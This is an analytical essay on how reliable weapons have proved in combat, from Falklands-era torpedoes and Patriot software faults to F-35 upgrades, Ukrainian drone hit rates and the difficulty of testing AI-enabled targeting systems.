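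In *¿Listas para el combate?*, an article in an Argentine naval journal, Sciaroni (2014) reconstructs the choice from the officers' accounts. Jonathan Powis, the navigating officer, recalled that the discussion was short. The wire had broken in more than two-thirds of Tigerfish firings, and the fuze often failed. A broken wire was a nuisance with a practice torpedo, but with a live one it meant an armed weapon out of control near the submarine. In one acceptance trial, a Tigerfish had nearly sunk the submarine that fired it.

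| | Mark 8 | Tigerfish |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5,000 yards at 45 knots | 14,000 yards at 35 knots, or 31,600 at 24 |
| Guidance | None | Wire, then its own sonar |
| Warhead | 805 pounds | 295 pounds |

Tigerfish could attack from much further away, but the Mark 8 had a far larger warhead, which was useful against an armoured cruiser. The captain, Christopher Wreford-Brown, chose the Mark 8 and planned to use Tigerfish only if the cruiser's escorts kept him from a good position. He had to raise his periscope and get within about 1,400 yards. He fired three torpedoes in case some missed, and two hit. The *Belgrano* sank, and 323 people died.

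According to the Ministry of Defence, Argentina's major warships then stayed within 12 miles of their coast for the rest of the war. A torpedo that worked therefore had a large effect on the campaign, although a hit by a Tigerfish might have done the same.

On 25 June the submarine *Onyx* tried to sink the wreck of *Sir Galahad* as a war grave. Two Tigerfish failed even though the target was motionless and the conditions were ideal, so *Onyx* sank it with a Mark 8. Sciaroni blames the torpedoes' batteries and thinks the same would probably have happened to *Conqueror*. Two failures alone don't show that, since they are consistent with a torpedo that works up to 78% of the time. But only 40% of the first Tigerfish trials, in 1973, were satisfactory. An early version failed its acceptance trials in 1979, but the navy began issuing it the next year.

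The Mark 8 was reliable only on some submarines. On *Conqueror* and similar boats, crews had spent about 15 years making it work properly with their equipment. The newer *Spartan* had a modern fire-control computer that handled the old torpedo badly, and its version of Tigerfish could not attack ships. *Spartan*'s captain, James Taylor, reported that submarines like his had practically no ability to sink ships and that the Mark 8 had to be withdrawn.

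The navy did learn from Tigerfish. It improved the torpedo after the war. When trials of its successor, Spearfish, revealed severe reliability problems in 1988, the navy delayed accepting it and paid for a major repair programme.

### The *San Luis*

The German-built *San Luis* was Argentina's only submarine at sea for most of the campaign. It carried 10 wire-guided SST-4 torpedoes and 14 older American Mark 37s. On 19 April its fire-control computer broke down for good. The crew then had to calculate each shot by hand and could guide only one torpedo at a time.

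*San Luis* made three attacks:

- On 1 May it fired an SST-4 at a British frigate from about 9,500 yards. It lost contact with the torpedo after two minutes and heard no explosion.
- On 8 May it fired a Mark 37 at what seemed to be a submarine but was probably a shoal of krill.
- Early on 11 May it fired an SST-4 at the frigate *Alacrity* from 5,600 yards. The wire broke within minutes, and the crew later heard a small metallic bang.

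The crew of the British frigate *Arrow*, which was sailing with *Alacrity*, later found dents in the noise-making decoy their ship towed. The last torpedo may have hit the decoy without exploding, in which case both the wire and the fuze failed. The submarine's captain, Fernando Azcueta, reported that his weapon system was unreliable.

The Argentine navy had ample evidence before the war that its SST-4 torpedoes were unreliable. Only eight of the first 19 test firings ran without trouble, but the navy accepted the torpedo anyway. Between 1980 and March 1982, only one in eight ran without trouble. The submarine command asked for a test with a live warhead in 1975 and again in 1977, but the navy refused both times, so the shot on 1 May 1982 was the first with a live warhead. Maintenance was also poor. Argentina lacked the instruments to service the torpedoes' gyroscopes, and one of the two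 SST-4s that *San Luis* fired had an out-of-date battery. The manufacturer, AEG, at first blamed the crews, but later found an unreliable fuze and cracks that let in water and made the torpedoes run deep. It offered Argentina free spare parts that autumn. AEG responded faster than the Argentine navy had, perhaps because an arms exporter needs future customers.

Sciaroni argues that the two navies had similarly bad modern torpedoes, and the main difference was that the British knew it. *Conqueror*'s officers had heard about the failed trials, so they could choose another weapon. The Argentine navy had been reluctant to tell people about its own failed trials, and its submarine captains sailed believing that the SST-4 was robust.

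*San Luis* returned to port on 19 May, two days before the British landed. Its sister ship *Salta* was still testing SST-4 torpedoes on 24 May, when two started their motors but stayed in their tubes. Argentina therefore had no submarine at sea to oppose the landing. A boat with working torpedoes could probably have stayed at sea and might have sunk a frigate or a transport, although the British had chosen San Carlos partly because they could protect it against submarines.

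The British did not know how bad the SST-4 torpedo was, and its maker's advertising had led them to think it formidable. They hunted Argentine submarines throughout the campaign and used more anti-submarine weapons than they had expected to. Like the faulty Polaris warhead, the torpedo was useful to its owner as long as the enemy thought it worked.

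## Software faults in fielded weapons since 1991

When the fire-control computer on the *San Luis* broke down in 1982, the crew could still aim torpedoes by hand. Crews can't operate a modern missile battery or stealth fighter without its computers, so a software error can disable the weapon even when its hardware works.

### How software fails

Unlike torpedo exploders and tank gears, copies of a program do not vary or wear out, so a programming mistake is present in every unit from the first day. The mistake does no harm until something triggers it, such as an unusual input or a very long run.

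This limits what a large number of tests can show. If a program fails only after running for 20 hours, a thousand eight-hour tests will all succeed, but a single 21-hour test will fail. The rule of three works only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, and with software, testers can't easily know in advance which conditions matter.

Extra units do not protect against a shared fault like this, because a neighboring battery will make the same mistake in the same situation. But a repair is also easy to copy, so an army can load a corrected program into every unit it owns.

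Software can also fail its users without containing a mistake. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of American military accidents, points out that a program may meet every written requirement and still be too confusing to use in combat. In Ding's example, an ordinary refrigerator breaks down in a few physical ways, such as a gas leak, while a "smart" one may also stop cooling because its owner forgot to connect it to the new wi-fi network.

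### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

The US Army designed the Patriot air-defence system for use against Soviet aircraft in Europe. Batteries were supposed to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War of 1991, the Army used the Patriot against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound, and kept batteries running in fixed positions for days.

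GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Patriot system failed to track a Scud missile. After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where a Scud would be next. The radar then processed signals only from the range gate, a small area around that point. The computer confirmed the object as a Scud if it appeared there, but if the prediction was too far off, the Scud fell outside the gate and the system lost it.

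The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the program had to convert the count to seconds. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form:

$$\frac{1}{10} = 0.000110011001100\ldots \text{ (in binary)}$$

The computer could keep only as many digits as fitted in a 24-bit register. Dropping the rest made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was

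$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the shift passed about 137 metres. (These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere, the last one would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

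According to the computer scientist Robert Skeel, the slow clock affected the prediction so much because programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the program but not others. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the same error in both would have canceled out.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. It did not fire at an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

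The Army's Patriot office had known about the error for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. Because the shift grew steadily with time and the system stopped tracking at a shift of 50%, tracking would fail after 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that American crews never ran the system for as long as eight hours.

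The Army corrected the Patriot's software and released the new version on 16 February 1991. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Delays in arranging transport meant the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there. In the meantime, crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The warning would probably have been enough if it had specified how many hours was too long.

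The Israelis found the fault because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

The Army still repaired this fault much faster than the navies repaired their torpedoes. It had a correction five days after seeing the Israeli data, while the American navy took 22 months to fix its contact exploder.

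Working software would have given the soldiers at Dhahran a chance, but perhaps not a very good one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* mentions an influential study, co-written by the physicist Theodore Postol, that criticized the Patriot's performance in 1991. Iraq gained nothing lasting from the fault, since the fighting ended three days later. (Ding writes that the Scud caused more than a third of all American deaths in the war. By the usual count of about 148 killed in action, it was closer to a fifth.)

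### The friendly aircraft of 2003

Patriots did much better against missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They intercepted eight and probably the ninth.

The Patriot of 2003 was reliable but unsafe, as it also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. About ten days later another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery but hurt no one.

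In the two shootdowns, the Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Ding reports that when several Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track.

A separate system should have caught such errors. Military aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The Defense Science Board found that this system worked very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received little information from other radars, and some had only a weak connection to their own headquarters.

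Patriot crews were unlikely to correct the computer because the system ran largely automatically and the Army had trained them to trust the software. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. According to The Register (2004), a British investigation described them as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology.

Trusting the software made sense for the war that the Army had prepared for, in which many missiles would arrive at once. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in 30 days, over 4,000 for every enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 missions is one in 20,500. A trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have shown no such mistake about 95% of the time. Yet of the eleven targets that Patriots engaged, two were friendly, or 18%, because real targets were so rare. (Ding gives 25%, but this counts the F-16 incident,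 in which the Patriot was the target.)

The Patriot batteries had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and one battery fired at the Tornado under that exception. Postol told the newspaper that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was no reason to fire a Patriot at any aircraft.

The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the identification system after it performed badly in so many exercises. Part of the reason may be that the US Army operated the Patriots, but the people they killed served in the Royal Air Force and the US Navy. Aircraft of every service also used the identification system, so no single service was accountable for it.

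The Army's enemies gave it a strong reason to improve the Patriot's defense against missiles, and that part of the system did improve. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Pentagon spent $3 billion on this after 1991, but it also quotes a complaint that telling friend from foe "clearly was not a priority".

The Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. But a crew that uses this control to check a target may be too late to intercept a real missile. Iraq gained very little from these accidents, although some coalition pilots became afraid to fly near Patriots.

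### The F-22 at the date line, February 2007

In February 2007 a group of F-22s, then the newest American stealth fighters, left Hawaii for Okinawa on their first overseas deployment. When they crossed the 180th meridian, which the international date line mostly follows, several of their computer systems crashed at once. The pilots lost navigation and some of their communications, and restarting the computers did not help. They followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii in good weather.

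The Air Force apparently never published a technical explanation, so most of the details come from press reports, including a television interview with a retired general. At the 180th meridian, longitude jumps from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east, and a program that does not allow for this can produce nonsensical results. Years of flying over the continental United States could not have revealed such a fault, but one simulated flight across the Pacific probably would have.

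All the F-22s had the same fault, so none could lead the others home. The tankers ran different software and could guide them back. Programmers corrected the error within about two days, and the fighters reached Okinawa later that month. No enemy was nearby to exploit the failure, but in wartime or bad weather the Air Force might have lost the whole group.

### Did the Pentagon listen to users too late?

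Scholars have mostly explained accidents like these with two theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are inevitable in very complex systems where small problems spread quickly. Research on high reliability organisations suggests that experienced operators in an organisation that learns from its mistakes can keep even these systems safe.

Ding argues that both theories start too late, when the weapon is already in service. One study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety are made in the first stage of design.

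The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and its users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing controls, hidden faults that earlier testing by users would have found, and known faults that are too costly to fix. GAO had found similar problems in the early 1990s, reporting that vague or changing requirements and flawed tests were common in the Pentagon's most important software.

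Ding's clearest example of confusing controls is from 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending toward them. Aegis did not display the rate of change of altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued with his boss about this in the 1970s and lost. The contractor got one meeting of a few hours with the Navy to discuss the written requirements.

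In 2017 the crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* became confused about which station controlled the steering and propellers, and the ship hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy had installed touch-screen controls without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. When it later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

As a contrast, Ding describes Kessel Run, an Air Force software team that releases small changes often and works closely with users. In August 2021, the Air Force used the team's planning tool to schedule the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul. The tool began to fail because there were so many flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours.

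The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit Ding's argument fairly well. Testers had found before the war that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this or included it in the crews' training. Ding traces this to Raytheon, the main contractor, leaving evaluation until the end of software development. But users had been reporting poor identification for years, so at least part of the problem was that nobody with the power to fix it made it a priority.

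Dhahran fits less well. Closer contact with crews might have taught officials how long Patriots really ran. But Ding's claim that better organisation within the Army could not have prevented the deaths seems wrong. Programmers had received users' data and released a corrected version nine days before the attack. The Army then needed only to tell crews how often to restart their computers, or to ship the new version faster.

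The F-22 fault, which Ding does not discuss, looks like a simple gap in testing. The programmers presumably already knew that pilots would one day fly the aircraft across the Pacific, so hearing it from the pilots would probably not have helped.

Ding's evidence is three accidents and one success, all American. It does not show how often waterfall projects succeed, and the Patriot programme that misidentified the Tornado also stopped at least eight of nine missiles. Ding acknowledges that Kessel Run's success covered only one 17-day mission, and that an error in its planning tool would have done less harm than an error in a weapon.

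### The F-35 upgrade, 2023–2026

The F-35, the main American stealth fighter, is a harder test of Ding's argument because its developers are supposed to use Ding's recommended method of small, frequent releases. Its current upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), replaces the main computers, memory and cockpit displays. The aircraft needs this new hardware for later additions such as better electronic warfare.

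The F-35's TR-3 upgrade first flew in January 2023. That July the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets with the upgrade, according to the defence publisher Janes, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had to store them. The Pentagon began accepting them again a year later with cut-down software that was good enough for training. To make the new hardware more stable, programmers had disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had.

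By September 2024 the United States had accepted 36 of these jets and was withholding $5 million for each until it could fly in combat (Losey 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*). The withheld money gave the company some reason to finish the software, but $5 million is a small part of the price of an F-35.

Defense One (2025) reported that the programme office hoped to have the F-35's TR-3 upgrade ready for combat that year. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin announced "the completion of TR-3" and a record 191 deliveries to all customers (*F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025*, 2026).

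The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported in *F-35 Lightning II*, part of its March 2026 annual report to Congress, that the American services had received 158 jets with the TR-3 upgrade by the end of September 2025 and that none were ready for combat. It also reported that the latest TR-3 software was not fit for operational tests. In June 2026 the TR-3 jets still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

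The software for older F-35s also had problems. The test office called the newest version "predominantly unusable" for further operational tests during most of the year. (Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) mistakenly applied this quote to TR-3.) The table compares the last three versions for the older jets.

| Version | Releases planned | Releases needed | Months from first test flight to service | All planned functions? |
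|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 | No |

Frequent releases did not make this software reliable. In fiscal 2025, testers wrote 17 reports of faults in 30R08, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the faults affected functions that had worked in earlier versions but broke as programmers added new functions, which the test office blamed on inadequate checks. Ding could answer that the Pentagon often calls a project "agile" without really changing how it works. That may be true here, but that reply also makes the argument hard to disprove. User feedback seems to help only if programmers also retest what already worked.

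Pilots sometimes have to restart the F-35's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system does not record these restarts automatically and pilots often do not report them, so the official reliability figures omit many. Soldiers in Vietnam similarly cleared rifle jams without reporting them. The test office has recommended recording the restarts automatically every year since its 2022 report.

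The software delays also reduced availability. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time that American F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in 2025. Air Force officials partly blamed the new TR-3 jets. If all 158 of them had been in service and unable to perform some missions throughout 2025, the other jets would have averaged about 31%, so TR-3 explains at most about six points of the 13-point fall. Corrosion and shortages of spare parts also lowered the rate, and the programme office thinks it will need another $13.7 billion by 2031 to reach its readiness goals.

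The Pentagon often rewarded its contractors for the wrong things. From 2020 to 2023, it paid incentive fees for readiness levels that did not match what the services required. It also kept buying aircraft while underinvesting in parts and repair shops.

So far, no enemy appears to have gained from the F-35's software faults in battle. Air Force officials praised how F-35s performed in the war with Iran that began in February 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*). But officials have an interest in praising the aircraft, and the Air Force had given these F-35s the best parts and mechanics, which left less for the rest of the fleet. Iran was also a much weaker opponent than China would be.

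The larger F-35 modernization that depends on TR-3 is at least five years late and more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The delay may have given China time, but whether it matters depends on whether and when there is a war.

A stronger opponent could also look for software faults and trigger them on purpose. An enemy could mostly only hope that torpedoes would be duds, but someone who finds a security flaw in the F-35's software may be able to use it against every jet running that version. The test office planned nine cyber tests for fiscal 2025 but carried out only three, mainly because the test team had lost so many people. The year's tests still found new weaknesses.

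## Drones and AI-enabled weapons, 2022–2026

In Ukraine, Russia has made several advanced American weapons unreliable by jamming the satellite signals that steer them. The Ukrainians often noticed the failures within weeks, partly because they watch much of the front with drones. A fix for one of the weapons arrived about three months after the weapon itself.

### Guided shells and bombs under jamming

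In May 2024 The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. According to the assessments, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but Russian jamming reduced that to fewer than 10% within several months. The later figure is uncertain because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and nobody saw where many of them landed. Gunners still stopped using Excalibur, which also took longer to prepare than an ordinary shell, and the United States stopped sending it.

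A GPS receiver needs signals from at least four satellites, and a jammer drowns them out with noise. *Jamming JDAM*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that a receiver can sometimes detect where the noise comes from, ignore that direction and use satellites elsewhere in the sky. Several jammers in different places may defeat this. A jammed GPS-guided bomb still falls and explodes, but it is more likely to miss.

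JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, reached Ukraine in February 2023 and surprised the Russians. Within weeks, some bombs were missing by between 20 metres and more than a kilometre. American manufacturers supplied a version more resistant to jamming in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July. Even so, more than 60% of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year.

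Other weapons performed better. Nearly 90% of GBU-39s, a small American glide bomb, hit their targets, and the British Storm Shadow missile can navigate in two other ways when GPS fails. But a version of the GBU-39 adapted for ground launch performed badly. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was apparently referring to it when he said that soldiers in a desperate fight will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside".

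Giving up on a weapon after it fails three times in a row isn't a bad rule for soldiers, even though three tries is a tiny sample. They will seldom throw away a good weapon, because one that works 60% of the time fails all three tries only 6% of the time, compared with about half the time for one that works 20% of the time.

As with the Argentine bombs in 1982, the enemy's actions strongly affected how reliable these weapons were. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year. They also complained that they got no answer when they reported problems with Excalibur. An American official replied that the Pentagon and manufacturers sometimes found solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples.

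### Cost per hit

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that both sides use thousands of them every day. It also cites Ukrainian estimates that drones of all kinds contribute to up to 80% of hits on Russian targets.

FPV drones also fail often. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports statistics that Jajcay kept during six months with a Ukrainian drone team. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off. Of the flights, 43% ended with the drone exploding on its intended target. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, and in about 10% the drone hit but its warhead was a dud. Ukrainian jammers and radio interference from other drones each caused about 3% of flights to fail. The remaining flights,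 roughly 10%, failed because of pilot errors, dead batteries and other problems.

These results come from one team, but they fit what a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the official put the hit rate at 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots.

A drone that usually fails can still be worth buying. If each shot succeeds with probability $p$, a hit takes $1/p$ shots on average, so with a price of $c$ per shot

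$$\text{cost per hit} = \frac{c}{p}$$

Each of Jajcay's flights used about $500 of equipment, so each hit cost about $1,160, or about $1,550 if the team had to throw away every drone that couldn't take off. Guided shells at an assumed $100,000 each would cost $200,000 per hit if half of them hit and $1 million per hit if a tenth did. Even if only one drone flight in 100 scored a hit, the cost per hit would be about $50,000, still less than either figure for the shells.

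But mortars can cost less per hit than drones. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so mortars are cheaper per hit if more than about 9% of shells hit. Jajcay's team flew most of its missions against targets that another weapon had already struck, and fewer than one in ten missions did something only an FPV drone could do. Jajcay would advise NATO armies to buy mortars first, and fewer, better drones.

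By the same formula, doubling the success rate justifies paying up to twice as much per drone. Some drones now receive the pilot's signals through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to jamming, but they cost about twice as much as radio drones. In Jajcay's figures, jamming and interference stopped 37% of flights, and 68% of the rest succeeded. An otherwise equally reliable cable drone would therefore cost about $1,460 per hit, more than the radio drone. It would be cheaper per hit only where jamming and interference stopped more than half of radio drone flights.

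Both armies want cable drones despite their drawbacks, presumably because parts of the front are so heavily jammed and because pilots and time are scarce. Russia's large-scale use of them in 2024 surprised Ukraine, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his country was still "catching up".

Cost per hit does not measure how much damage a hit does. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended target in Russia, about ten arrive, according to a British analysis quoted by Euromaidan Press. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, each arrival costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million, often for damage that the Russians can quickly repair. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* still found that Ukraine's long-range drones had imposed severe costs on Russia between 2022 and early 2025, although air defences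 could shoot them down. Both findings can be right, because the British analysis describes attacks on well-defended targets, and many of Russia's factories and depots had little protection.

For a defender, the cost of a miss includes the damage that follows. Ukraine now sends small interceptor drones against Russia's Shaheds, long-range attack drones that can cost over $100,000. UNITED24 Media puts an interceptor's price at $3,000 to $5,000 and cites President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's figure of a 68% success rate. At that rate, the interceptors cost at most $7,400 per Shahed destroyed. They seem inexpensive even if the president's figure is generous, but this calculation leaves out the damage from Shaheds that get through, any of which may wreck a power station. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against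 Ukraine* reports that about 28% of the Russian strike drones hit something that month.

### Letting soldiers choose

Since August 2025, Ukrainian units have earned points for hits that the army's battlefield software confirms, and spent the points on drones and jammers in an online shop. The first order reached the front in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. More than 400 units have joined, and they ordered over 500,000 drones this way in less than a year, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* notes that the government also gets a running record of which weapons work.

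This comes close to a consumer market, because a crew whose drone fails sees the failure, knows who made the drone, bears the consequences and can order a different one the next week. Submarine captains in 1942 could not buy their torpedoes from another supplier. But the system rewards units for confirmed hits, so it gives them no reason to prefer a drone that is less likely to injure a bystander.

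The Pentagon has begun to buy small attack drones in a similar way. Soldiers fly competing models in contests called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon orders from the winners. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that only 24% of the drones in the first contest reached 10 km. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models that entered the long-distance part reached 15 km.

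That is a big improvement, although reaching 15 km doesn't show how often a model will do so. Soldiers made 1,858 flights with 23 models, or about 81 per model. Even 81 flights without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 3.6%.

A contest also rewards only what it tests. In June 2025, the Pentagon office that now runs the Gauntlets had a handful of companies try their drones under jamming in Alaska. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) reports that the trial exposed several pitfalls.

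### Anduril's Altius and Ghost

Anduril, an American company that promises to build weapons faster than the traditional contractors, sent its Altius attack drones and Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius in 2024 because the drones lost contact and missed their targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. The first Ghosts also had trouble with jamming.

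Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* revealed that an Altius drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground in a US Air Force test in November 2025 and a second spiralled down. On the day of the test, the Pentagon announced that it would buy up to $50 million more of the drones.

Anduril answered that "we do fail … a lot", and that it runs thousands of tests a year to find faults. According to the company's reply, which Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, engineers found a dangerous software fault in the Altius launcher during one trial, and the drone flew successfully two days later. The company also redesigned the Ghost after the trouble in Ukraine, with advice from its users there. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad press was "what happens when you disrupt an industry".

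The company has a point about the crashes, because they are weak evidence without the number of flights that went well. Its own figure of more than 2,000 flying hours for Altius has a similar gap, since Reuters could not find out how many flights went badly. Failures in Ukraine are also harder to excuse as part of development, because soldiers there needed the drones to work. Later deliveries may have been better. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it had recently received.

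In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software shut down together because they weren't following their instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril says boats had to be towed ashore because of a software fault, which it then fixed. Having more boats gave no protection, as with the F-22s at the date line.

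### Helsing's HX-2

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, an attack drone that can pick out targets with AI. A pilot confirms the choice and the drone completes the attack on its own. Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026), in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, relay a Bloomberg report that Ukraine had put off further orders and that some of the drone's AI components were missing. Helsing (2026) called the report misleading. The company said the unit that had tested the HX-2 at the front wanted more than 1,000 of them, and that the drone had hit its target almost every time in military tests.

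The published results depend heavily on where the drone flew and who was counting:

| Setting | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, 2025 | 25% of the drones could launch | German defence ministry presentation |
| Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 cases | Ukrainian document |
| Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | At or close to 100% hits | Helsing |
| Three weeks of tests in Portugal under GPS jamming, autumn 2026 | 100% hits | Helsing |
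| German live-fire trials, November 2026 | Passed, number of shots and hits undisclosed | German procurement office |

The first two rows come from Kyiv Post and Militarnyi's *WELT*. The last two come from Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026) and Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026).

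Five hits in 14 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate between 13% and 65%, which excludes anything close to 100%. Both sets of figures may be correct. The Sparrow missile also did far better in tests than in Vietnam. Militarnyi reports that journalists at the German newspaper Die Welt traced the HX-2's misses mostly to causes other than Russian air defence, such as unstable video and awkward touch controls. A crew can more easily work around these problems on a quiet test range.

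The drone seems to have improved. A reporter joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The motor failed to start at first, and the crew gave up after a second try because of cloud. On their next outing they hit a truck. Their sergeant said Helsing's earlier drone had also begun badly, but hit more than half of its targets after the company acted on soldiers' complaints.

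Rozouvan quotes an unnamed industry source as saying that by October 2026 Ukrainian units had flown thousands of missions with the HX-2 and wanted more. But the German government pays for the drones, and soldiers will accept free weapons they would never buy, so this demand is weaker evidence than it would be if the units were paying.

### Why learned systems are hard to assure

Engineers write ordinary programs line by line, but they train modern AI systems on examples, which produces a huge set of numbers that nobody can read like a program. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) quotes two safety researchers who conclude that the usual ways of assuring software don't apply to these systems. They are opaque, may respond differently to the same input, and can change as they learn from new data.

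They are also least dependable in situations that their training didn't cover. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street. A weapon can fail in the same way, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, explain. Imagine that engineers train a targeting system on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it until it does well there. Those adjustments may make it worse in the tropics, and nobody will find out before a war. (Newport made much the same mistake when it tested magnetic exploders at a single latitude.)

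Testing a weapon in every condition it might face takes many trials. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and light, and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% in each combination would take about 300 trials without a failure, or 18,000 in all. Simulations reduce the number of physical trials needed, but only for conditions they model accurately.

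An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions. If a system misidentifies one vehicle in 100 in tests, and the enemy learns which camouflage pattern causes the mistake, it can paint that pattern on every vehicle. The test average then no longer predicts how often the system will fail. According to its crew, the HX-2 can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed, so Russian troops might be able to use wrecks as bait if the pilot doesn't notice.

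Updates create a third difficulty. Retraining a system to resist a new kind of jamming can change how it behaves in other situations, so trials of the old version become weaker evidence about the new one. If testers run 100 trials a month without a failure and the software changes every month, direct testing of any one version can't show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3%. A fleet that flies thousands of missions a month collects trials much faster, but its crews are far more likely to notice that a drone missed a tank than that it chose a civilian van as its target.

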